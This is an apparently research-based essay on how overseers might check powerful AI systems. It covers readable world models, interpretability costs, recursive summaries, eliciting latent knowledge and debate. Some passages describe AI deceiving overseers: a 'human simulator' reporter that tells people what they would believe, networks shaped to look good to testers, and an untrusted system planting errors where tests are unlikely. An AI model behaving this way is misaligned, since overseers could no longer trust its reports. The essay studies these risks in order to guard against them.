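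Such an explanation would have to include much of what the network has learned about the world. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the example of a system that has discovered chemicals that improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. If the explanation gains every fact that the network learns during training, an estimate of the harm from using those chemicals could include damage to the ozone layer. In effect, the explanation would contain a world model that only the algorithm could use.

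The center plans to build this explanation by observing the network throughout training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from its code except what it does. A finished network might be equally hard to analyze. The center hopes that building the explanation will take no more computation than training the network, which would roughly double the total computation.

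### The state of the programme in 2026

The clearest results so far concern untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple networks with random weights and random inputs. Their algorithm estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. It starts with the averages and variances of the inputs, then calculates the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn. For more accuracy, it can also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a bell curve.

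Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers, each n units wide, their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε² to reach an error of ε, while sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². The proof requires polynomial activation functions and a fairly small ε. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer, which is encouraging for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

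But a random network has no learned structure to explain, so the results support the estimation method without testing whether anyone can find explanations for trained networks. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that the center doesn't yet fully understand any nontrivial problem in which structure has to be identified, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

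Flagging unusual behavior is further off. According to the Alignment Research Center, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and researchers have mostly set it aside while they work on explaining why networks perform well.

David Matolcsi, who left the center in January 2025, became very skeptical of the programme. One of his objections was that some facts have no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is how people write, and no analysis of the network could derive it. If an explanation can take such facts as given, it might also take as given that the network always behaves well when asked to, which would leave the danger unexplained. Christiano answered in 2026 that explanations may take facts about the data as given but must account for everything the network computes from them. They should also favor simple facts.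 The link between two names is simple, but a claim that a large network always behaves well is about as complicated as the network itself. He expects this distinction to work but says the center has not tested it yet.

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, gives the programme about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every network's behavior has an explanation, but less likely than not that people can find those explanations with reasonable effort. If the programme is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

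### Proofs that nobody reads

Proof checking is a much more mature way to rely on a text that nobody has read. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program can check each one against a short list of rules. People can then rely on the proof without understanding why it works or trusting the machine that found it. They need to trust only the checker, which can be small enough for experts to read in full.

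A famous example concerns whole numbers that satisfy a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The question is whether someone could color every whole number red or blue without making any such triple all one color. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed by computer that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to color 7,825 numbers, so no computer could try them all. The program ruled out enormous groups of colorings at once, and the resulting proof took up about 200 terabytes.

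The steps of the proof are simple. If 3 and 4 are red, then 5 has to be blue, and if 12 is blue as well, then 13 has to be red. To check a typical step, a program assumes that the step is false and follows forced colors like these until some number would have to be both red and blue. A person could check one step by hand, but at 3,000 characters to a page, 200 terabytes of text would fill about 67 billion pages, which would take one person more than a million years to read at an ordinary speed. Mathematicians accept the result because programs have checked the proof.

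Machines now also write proofs in more conventional mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it hasn't made public. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs that a small program called a kernel checks. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

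Even with a Lean proof, someone has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. If a faulty definition of "prime number" excluded every number, Lean's kernel would accept a proof that all primes are even, because there would be no counterexamples. But statements and definitions are usually much shorter than proofs, so there is far less to read.

The Alignment Research Center's explanations give weaker protection than proofs because its algorithm doesn't have to verify an explanation's claims about a network. The center argues that the process that builds the explanation during training can come with its own guarantee of accuracy on average, and that some facts about a network have no short proof. That may be so, but people would then have to trust this process as well as the algorithm, whereas it doesn't matter where a formal proof came from.

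### Premises that a checker cannot test

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it doesn't check whether the premises describe the world correctly. The verifier in guaranteed safe AI has the same limit, so the guarantee about the heated room fails when someone opens a window.

A proof checker can't establish that the premises are true, but this hardly matters in mathematics, because the premises are few and familiar. Most theorems in Lean depend on no more than three axioms beyond the rules of the language itself. In a world model, almost everything is a premise. Someone has to measure how fast concrete weakens, how many people an infected person meets and how much water a river carries in spring. People can therefore rely on a checker instead of reading the long chains of reasoning that lead from a world model to a verdict on a plan, but they still have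 to find out whether the model is true.

People can partly check a model they cannot read by testing its predictions. If 3,000 randomly chosen predictions are all correct, we can be about 95 percent confident that the model is wrong in fewer than one in a thousand cases of the same kind. To be equally confident that it is wrong in fewer than one in a million, we would need about three million predictions, all correct. Such tests are practical for forecasts of tomorrow's weather, but not for predictions about the side effects of a technology that nobody has used yet.

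The tests also assume that the model's errors were not arranged to escape detection. The Alignment Research Center is willing to learn facts about the environment from samples because the environment isn't designed to fool anyone. It refuses to judge a trained network from samples, because training may have shaped the network to look good to its testers. A world model describes nature, but if an untrusted AI system wrote it, that system could have put errors where people are unlikely to test.

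### Readable theories in Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, takes a position between reading all of a world model and reading none of it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It combines a world model, which generates theories to account for the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The system could serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI system's plan will cause harm and blocks the plan if that probability is too high.

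Bengio and colleagues want the theories to consist, as far as possible, of statements that people can interpret. They don't ask the same of the inference machine, which draws conclusions from the theories and can be a large neural network. Proof checking similarly allows an opaque process to draw conclusions from readable premises, but the inference machine gives estimates without proofs.

The system wouldn't rely on a single best theory, as learning the prior does in its simplest form. It would weigh all the theories that fit the data:

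P(harm | plan) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | plan, theory)

Suppose one theory has a 90 percent probability and implies that a plan has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, while another has a 10 percent probability and implies a 30 percent chance. The overall risk is about 3 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely theory. An overseer who read only the more likely theory would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 30.

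With a realistic number of theories, nobody could read them all or calculate the sum exactly. The neural network would have to approximate the sum, and Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve as the network gets more computation. Readable theories would still be useful if the system could pick out the few that contribute most to the risk. In the example, the overseer could read the less likely theory and ask for an experiment to test it before anyone carried out the plan.

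## What readability costs in length and performance

Scientist AI, Dalrymple's audits and Ruthenis's searchable text all depend on theories that people can read. If readable theories turn out to be much longer than unreadable ones, or to make much worse predictions, developers will be tempted to use the unreadable ones. Researchers have measured the difference in several small settings, and they can calculate it exactly for some logical statements.

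### Thirty clauses and a billion alternatives

Suppose a water company has thirty pumping stations with two pumps each, and the supply is safe if at least one pump works at every station. If x₁ means that the first pump at station 1 works and y₁ means that the second one does, the rule is

(x₁ or y₁) and (x₂ or y₂) and … and (x₃₀ or y₃₀)

These thirty clauses fit on a page. An operator might prefer a list of alternatives, each naming a set of pumps that is enough to keep the water flowing. The list has two entries for one station and four for two stations: x₁ and x₂; x₁ and y₂; y₁ and x₂; y₁ and y₂. Every further station doubles the list, so thirty stations need 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, entries. Each entry names thirty pumps, so at one word per pump the list would take about 1,100 reader-years.

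No equivalent list would be shorter. The list has to cover all 2³⁰ cases in which exactly one pump works at each station. An entry that covered two of these cases could not mention either pump at a station where they differ, so it would also cover a case in which both pumps there had failed. Each case therefore needs its own entry. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2011) use formulas of this form to prove that a list of alternatives can be exponentially longer than a set of clauses with the same meaning.

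People still use the longer notation because it makes some questions easier to answer. Darwiche and Marquis compare more than a dozen notations by their length and by which questions a computer can answer quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. One such question is whether a set of requirements can all be met at once. If the requirements are written as a list of alternatives, a computer only has to find one entry that doesn't contradict itself. Clauses are harder to check because they can share variables, so a choice that satisfies one clause may break another. No known method is quick for every set of clauses, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

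The pump clauses share no variables, so the short version is also easy to query. Darwiche and Marquis compare worst cases. They count a notation as slow if no quick method can answer queries on every text written in it, even if most of the texts people write are easy. They judge length by the worst case too, and some facts are short as a list of alternatives but exponentially long as clauses. Their results imply that no notation can be both reasonably short and quick to query for every body of knowledge, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Because these are worst cases, the results don't imply that a readable account of the real world would be a billion times too long.

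The arrangement of a text can matter as much as its notation. A decision diagram tests one variable at a time and branches on its value. Suppose a diagram has to check that each of thirty lamps matches its switch. The diagram stays small if it tests each switch followed by its lamp, but if it tests all the switches first, it has to represent 2³⁰ combinations of switch settings before it reaches the first lamp.

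Darwiche and Marquis also distinguish notations that people can read and write fairly easily from notations meant for computers to query, and they note that the most powerful query notations are unsuitable for people. One of these allows "and" only between parts that share no variables. For some facts it is exponentially shorter than a list of alternatives, and a computer can use it to answer just as many of Darwiche and Marquis's questions quickly. The pump rule already has this form, but converting other knowledge into it is hard and can produce a large nested graph.

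An overseer might want two versions of a world model, one in clauses for people to audit and one for machines to query, so that making the model readable doesn't slow down queries. If both versions were formal, a program could check that they mean the same thing, although that check might be slow. This wouldn't help with a neural network, because nobody has a readable version to compare it with.

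### How networks store more concepts than neurons

Neural networks can save space in a way that makes them harder to read. In interpretability research, a "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a dog's ear. The simplest arrangement would give each feature its own neuron, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that very small networks can learn to store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several neurons. The paper describes this arrangement, called superposition, as networks "simulating larger networks".

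Two neurons can store three features in this way. For example, the network might represent feature A by the activities (1, 0), B by (−0.5, 0.87) and C by (−0.5, −0.87). To measure how strongly a feature is present, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in that feature's pattern, adds the results, and treats any negative total as zero. If only A is present, the totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the network correctly registers A alone. If A and B are both present, it registers each at half strength. If all three are present, their patterns cancel and it registers nothing.

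These errors matter little if the features are rare. If each of the three is present one percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more will occur together only about three times in 10,000. The network can therefore represent three features with two neurons and almost always be right.

Superposition, in which a network represents several concepts with the same neurons, makes the network harder to read. For example, if a neuron is positive when concept A is present and negative when B or C is, its activity has no single meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, explains that superposition makes training more efficient because a network can represent more concepts with limited computing power. According to the review, building networks whose neurons each have one meaning may be impractical until researchers have orders of magnitude more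 computing power.

### Dictionaries with millions of entries

If a network has compressed its features into fewer neurons than it has features, people can try to undo the compression with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the activity of the first as a sum of a few entries from a much larger dictionary. Training rewards it for rebuilding the original activity accurately while using few entries at a time. In the example with two neurons, an ideal dictionary would have three entries, one for each feature. People or language models then label each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it.

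The dictionaries for large models are very long. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, built one with 16 million entries for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, using 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. If each entry were explained in 20 words, one full-time reader would need about 11 years to read them all. An institution could manage that much reading, but it would have only a glossary of the network's concepts and would still need an account of what the network does with them.

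The rebuilt activity is also never quite the same as the original. OpenAI reported that when it replaced GPT-4's activity with the version rebuilt from the dictionary, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. A reader who relied on the dictionary would miss whatever accounts for the lost performance.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but slowly. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied the method to language-model embeddings of scientific papers, which are lists of numbers that summarize each paper's text. The error was proportional to n^(−α), where n is the number of dictionary entries and α was between 0.12 and 0.18. At that rate, halving the error takes a dictionary between 47 and 323 times as large. If the same rate held for GPT-4, though it may not, halving the error would take between 750 million and five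 billion entries.

A dictionary can also rebuild the activity well and still contain the wrong concepts. Researchers usually can't check this because they don't know which concepts a network uses. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model whose own neurons were easy to interpret, so that they knew what a good dictionary should contain. They then gave a sparse autoencoder exactly the right number of entries. Even under these easy conditions, it recovered the concepts only approximately. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the entries that best matched the true neurons had an average similarity of 0.465. A related method, which learns to predict a component's output from its input, did better but still scored only 0.709.

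Describing the connections between concepts adds more text, though perhaps less than their number suggests. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection of interpretability research, reports that removing the least effective 70 percent of the direct connections between parts of a trained network increased its prediction error by only 0.01 on the usual scale. But helpful and harmful connections came in all sizes, so keeping only the largest would leave out some that mattered and include others that did not.

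### Measuring explanations in bits

Ruthenis expects the shortest description to be readable, and some interpretability researchers have tried judging explanations by their length. The usual measure for a sparse autoencoder is the number of entries active at once. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) argues that this is only a stand-in for description length, and that the two sometimes give different results.

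An explanation can use fewer dictionary entries than another and still be longer. Picking one entry from a dictionary of 16 million takes 24 bits, and picking one from a dictionary of 1,000 takes ten. An explanation that uses 100 entries from the large dictionary therefore needs 2,400 bits to name them, while one that uses 200 entries from the small dictionary needs 2,000. In tests on images of handwritten digits, choosing the dictionary by description length gave more intuitive results in such cases.

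*Interpretability as Compression* also requires that people can interpret each entry separately and then combine the meanings. A model that an overseer can read in parts must meet a similar requirement. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise treats conciseness, measured in bits, as one of several virtues of an explanation.

Another approach measures an explanation by the length of the proof it makes possible. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small networks trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Running a network on every possible input proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but for four numbers from 0 to 63 this takes about 16.8 million runs. Someone who understands the network can write a much shorter proof. The shorter proofs tended to guarantee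 less, because each had to allow for the worst that the unexplained parts might do. Small unexplained errors in different parts of the network also added up, which weakened the guarantee further.

This is a direct measurement of the trade-off between proof length and precision, though only for a task that a person could program in one line. It also gives a reason to understand the network well, since a more faithful account of it gave a stronger guarantee for a proof of the same length.

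### Networks with most of their connections removed

Researchers can train a network to be easier to read from the start, instead of explaining an ordinary one afterward. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every part of the network to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. Each neuron then has so few connections that it is hard for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

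They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

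The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another records which mark opened it. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. A person can understand every part of the circuit.

Reading a circuit can also warn an overseer how a model will fail. In another task, the model must close a list with either one bracket or two. The circuit marks each opening bracket, averages these marks over all the text so far, and closes with two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

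Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Better training methods could reduce this, but part of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. Computer chips process weights in solid blocks, and in a sparse model most of each block would be zeros. On the H100, a widely used AI chip, the circuits built for solid blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while all the others together perform about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues think that even a chip designed for sparse networks could not make them as efficient as ordinary ones, and that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable AI.

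At a fixed size, a sparser model is easier to read but worse at predicting code. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and prediction. This is encouraging, but only within the range tested. The researchers could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this problem as unsolved.

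Reading a larger network would also take more work. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. At nine connections a day, explaining a network with ten million would take over 4,000 working years. The bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the short account leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance, so parts of even a sparse network may be unreadable.

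### Small circuits that mislead

These circuits may not describe what the models really do. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori repeated the work with simple stories instead of code, and sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. But the same search also found a circuit for a nonsense task Drori invented, in which the correct next word was "when" after a sentence about a woman and "is" after one about a man. That circuit had about 30 parts and was right over 95 percent of the time. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about ten parts. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled that circuit from parts that normally do something else.

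Another test used sentences with two names, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. In the examples that Drori used for the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When the genders were the same, the full model chose correctly 81 percent of the time, but many of the circuits the search found were almost always wrong.

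Drori concludes that the problem is the search method and that sparse training may still be promising. But the 16-fold reduction in size also depends on the search method. If faithful circuits are larger, the true reduction could be more or less than 16-fold. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with a better method.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid this problem by studying one weight at a time in the complete network. They set the weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short Python rule describing those places. They count the weight as interpretable only if the rule also works on new text.

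| Network | Nonzero weights with a reliable short rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code by OpenAI | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories by Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, and a person doesn't have to examine each weight. But each rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, and 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the best network have no reliable rule. If those weights lack short explanations because they have many separate uses, a full description of the network would be much longer than we would expect from the weights that do have reliable rules.

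### A cheaper form of sparsity

Korznikov and colleagues used another kind of sparsity in the model they built to test dictionaries. They allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block to be active at a time, without restricting the connections. To measure readability, they had a language model describe what activates a neuron and then use that description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new passages. The predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50 percent for guessing.

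The dense model needed only 1,024 neurons in each block, so this form of readability required eight times the width. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense block to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This indicates how much meaning superposition can pack into a single neuron when neurons are limited.

They also trained 35 models of different widths and sparsities and fitted a formula to the prediction error:

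error = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width relative to a standard size and K is the number of neurons active at once. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the error by about 3 percent, and making the model about 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. Many large language models already use designs that add width without a proportional increase in computation, so Korznikov and colleagues suggest that very sparse models may not have to sacrifice performance.

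An eightfold overhead is far more practical than one of 100 to 1,000 times, but the two figures are for different standards of readability. Korznikov and colleagues require that people can tell what a neuron responds to, while Gao and colleagues also want the connections to be few enough to trace. An overseer who wants to know why a model predicts a flood needs the connections as well. Korznikov and colleagues also studied a tiny model, with five layers, trained on short children's stories.

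### World models written as programs

A program avoids superposition because each variable and rule has its own place in the text. It can also take less computation to run than a neural network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes WorldCoder, in which a language model writes the world model in Python. The agent plans by running this code, without calling the language model again. A neural world model of the same environment would need a full pass through the network for every step it predicts.

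Most of the computation goes into writing the program. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), a language model proposes edits, and a search procedure keeps the versions that best explain recorded events. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that such methods often use a lot of computation because the agents repeatedly write, revise and query their programs. For simple domains, the financial cost can be trivial. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports spending about two dollars on language models for all its experiments with games.

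In the Connect Four experiment, a language model received the rules and some sample games and wrote a program that eventually predicted every test move correctly. An ordinary search algorithm then used this readable program to look ahead and choose moves, and it beat the same language model choosing moves directly by 29 games to one. However, Connect Four is a well-known game with a few fixed rules, which the language model was given.

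As that paper's title suggests, accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good play. A program could be right about every move in a sample of games and still mishandle a situation that never came up in them, such as a full board, which a planner searching thousands of positions may well reach. If the program is short, a reader could spot the missing rule.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), whose authors include employees of two companies, compares programs with neural models more directly. Verified programs predicted 20 steps exactly, while a small neural network and a language model that predicted one step at a time accumulated errors until their forecasts collapsed. Small errors compound over many steps, as in the formula Dalrymple and colleagues use for guarantees. But the comparison covers only worlds that people can describe in symbols and whose rules they can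 write down. The paper leaves worlds made of raw images to learned models.

Chance and missing information make the task harder. *CASSANDRA* (2026), which proposes a system for random environments, points out that WorldCoder assumes a world without chance. It adds that PoE-World and the system from *One Life to Learn* can handle some randomness, but that nobody has tested them in complex random environments. An epidemic is one such environment, because the same measures can stop one outbreak but not another.

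The programs are also short. *Mind-Studio* (2026) writes models of games in which the player can't see everything. Each request to the language model can return at most 8,192 tokens, which is about 800 lines, or 16 pages, at ten tokens to a line. The system then replays recorded games, shows the language model up to 20 wrong predictions, and prompts it to correct the program, at most three times. A person could read the result in an afternoon, but a program that models a city would presumably be far longer. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), programs are easier to verify and reuse than learned models, but developers have to build a new one for each environment.

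In *Code World Model* (2026), an AI agent keeps the rules and state of a simulated world in a program, and a neural network turns that state into realistic video. People could inspect the rule for when a dam breaks without understanding how the network draws water. This keeps the unreadable network separate from the rules, provided that the overseer bases decisions on the program and not on the video.

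### Rudin's case for simple models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the common assumption that readable models are less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that on many problems with tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a meaningful measurement, simple models are as accurate as complicated ones.

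One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS uses a questionnaire with more than 100 questions, and its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues found a model with three rules that was about as accurate on data from Florida. The model predicts a new arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, or has more than three earlier offenses. Otherwise it predicts none.

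Her general argument is that many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well. If there are enough of these models, at least one is likely to be simple. Finding it can take a lot of computation, but the result may be no less accurate.

This is a strong argument for courts, hospitals and banks, where someone has already chosen the columns of data. It is weaker for text and images, which don't come with meaningful columns, and Rudin limits her claim about simple models accordingly. Her example also depends partly on rearrest being hard to predict. Neither COMPAS nor the three rules predict it well, so there was little accuracy to lose. With more data and a more predictable subject, fewer models would fit equally well, and the simplest might not be among them.

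### A test at scale

Where readability added little length and barely reduced performance, people had usually supplied the concepts. The columns of a court record already have names, and so do the squares of a Connect Four board. OpenAI's sparse networks had to form their own concepts from raw text, and they needed at least 100 times as much compute as ordinary networks of similar ability. A world model for a flood-prone city would use both kinds of concepts. It could take river levels and pump failures from existing records, but it might have to form its own concepts to model how rumors affect an evacuation.

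The factor of 100 to 1,000 comes from small networks trained on Python and applies to one way of making them readable. Gao and colleagues want to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. If the factor fell to ten along the way and the circuits stayed small and faithful, governments could probably afford readable models for their most important decisions. Gao and colleagues also consider that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. In that case, circuits for harder tasks would stay large however much computation researchers used to make the models sparse.

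The most useful test for programs would be a real forecasting problem with chance, missing data and no known rules, such as hospital admissions during an epidemic. Researchers could give the same records to a neural network and to a system that writes code, then compare their forecasts for a later outbreak and record the length of the program. If a few thousand lines forecast as well as the network, a readable model would need little extra length and lose no accuracy in at least one field that matters to overseers. If each gain in accuracy took thousands more lines of special cases, researchers could measure how much longer the program has to be for a more accurate forecast.

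## Whether summaries and machine-given answers can be trusted

If readable world models prove too long or too expensive, overseers will have only indirect access. Even if a model were readable, most overseers would depend on machine-written summaries and answers if it were a billion pages long. They would need a way to tell whether a summary omits anything important and whether an answer is true.

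### Summaries of summaries

A machine can summarize a text of any length by building a tree of summaries. It splits the text into pieces, summarizes each piece, joins the summaries, and repeats the process on the result. Suppose the original has a billion pages of 500 words, and each round turns ten pages into one. The first round leaves 100 million pages, and the ninth leaves a single page.

People can keep all the summaries, which come to about 111 million pages. An overseer who finds a surprising sentence on the top page can read the ten pages beneath it, pick the one the sentence came from, and go down another level. Reaching the original text this way means reading 91 pages, which takes a little over three hours at an ordinary speed.

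But the overseer can only look up what the top page mentions. After the first round the machine works from summaries alone, so a fact it leaves out in that round can't return later. If every round has the same chance of keeping a fact, its chance of reaching the top page falls quickly:

| Chance of surviving each round | Chance of reaching the top page |
|---|---|
| 99% | 91% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
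| 10% | one in a billion |

Each round discards nine-tenths of the words, so an ordinary detail has roughly a 10 percent chance of surviving one. An important fact is more likely to survive if its importance is clear from the pages being summarized, but sometimes it isn't. If a thousand scattered pages each mention a small leak into the same river, no single leak is important enough to include in a summary of ten pages. The machine could reasonably omit them all, even though together they would poison a city's water.

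### OpenAI's book summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this method on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained versions of GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens, or about three pages, at a time. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. People wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, judging each one only against the text directly beneath it in the tree, so nobody had to read a whole book to give feedback. The researchers estimate that each training example would have cost over 50 times as much without the tree.

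In the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated its summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 percent scored 5, but on average they were significantly worse than human-written ones. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries from any single step, because errors from every level accumulate.

One of these errors came from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A model that reads only this summary in the next round cannot correct the error. Wu and colleagues expected similar trouble with mystery novels, where a detail may turn out to matter 200 pages later, and with a slow build-up of love or resentment that no chapter summary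 would mention.

Longer summaries preserved more information. When another model answered questions about books and film scripts, its answers scored 21.0 on a standard measure of overlap with the correct ones if it used the summaries one level below the top, and 18.5 if it used only the final summary. Moving the boundaries between pieces also changed the summaries considerably. An overseer could therefore run the tree several times with different boundaries and check any fact that appears in only some versions, though this would not reveal a fact missing from all of them.

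Today's models can take in far more text at once, so they would probably see the whole chapter and be less likely to mistake a dance for a proposal. A model that could summarize 1,000 pages in one would need only three rounds to summarize a billion pages, and it could connect any leaks that appeared within the same 1,000 pages. But however good the model was, the top page would still have only 500 words to summarize 500 billion.

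An overseer can avoid some of these omissions by asking questions instead of reading a summary. A machine asked to find leaks into one river can search all billion pages for them, even if it would have left them out of a summary as unimportant. But the overseer still has to think of the question and decide whether to believe the answer.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about the second of those problems. In a standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predictor might represent the theft internally, but the video it predicts would still show a diamond. ARC wants to train a second network, the reporter, to examine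 the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can train the reporter only on situations they understand. They watch a video and answer the question themselves, and training rewards the reporter for giving the same answer. Two kinds of reporter would do well. A direct translator puts the predictor's representation of the diamond into words, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answer whenever people are right, so training on those cases doesn't favor either one. If a thief takes the diamond and fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

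Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse, because training would then favor the human simulator over the direct translator. If people answer 10,000 questions and a trick fools them in ten cases, the human simulator matches all 10,000 answers, while the direct translator matches only 9,990. More careful checking would reduce the mistakes, but people couldn't be sure they had found them all.

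An overseer who asks how a plan would affect a city's water could have the same problem. Suppose the world model represents a slow poison that no existing test detects. A human simulator would answer that the water is safe, because people who saw the test results would think so. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which a mapping between two models exists, but even when those conditions hold, training might produce a reporter that doesn't use the mapping.

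ARC invited outside researchers to propose solutions, and ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses one that rewards reporters for giving varied answers. If the predictor's internal state changes but the video stays the same, a direct translator's answer may change, while a human simulator's won't. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random number to pick one of the scenes a viewer would consider possible. Its answers vary but give no information about the diamond. If a human simulator is much simpler and faster than a direct translator, this reporter is too, so favoring simple or fast reporters wouldn't exclude it.

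These counterexamples show that a training method could produce a bad reporter, but not that it usually would. ARC looks for methods that work even in the worst case. That standard is demanding but reasonable if the reporter's answers determine whether a dangerous plan goes ahead. The problem is also less severe when parts of the world model are readable, because an overseer can demand the relevant parts along with the answer. A machine could still choose those parts selectively, a problem that debate is meant to address.

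### Debate over one disputed step

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the part of the argument they are shown. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system proposes a large change to a program and a second system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes a single step, which calls on a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge only has to check which version is in use and doesn't have to understand the whole change.

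Such a debate can save the judge an enormous amount of reading. If each claim depends on two smaller ones, the debaters can narrow an argument with a billion steps down to any one of them in 30 splits. The judge can also draw a conclusion about the steps they weren't shown. A critic who gains by exposing a false step has a strong reason to look for one, so if the critic finds none, that is evidence that the argument is sound.

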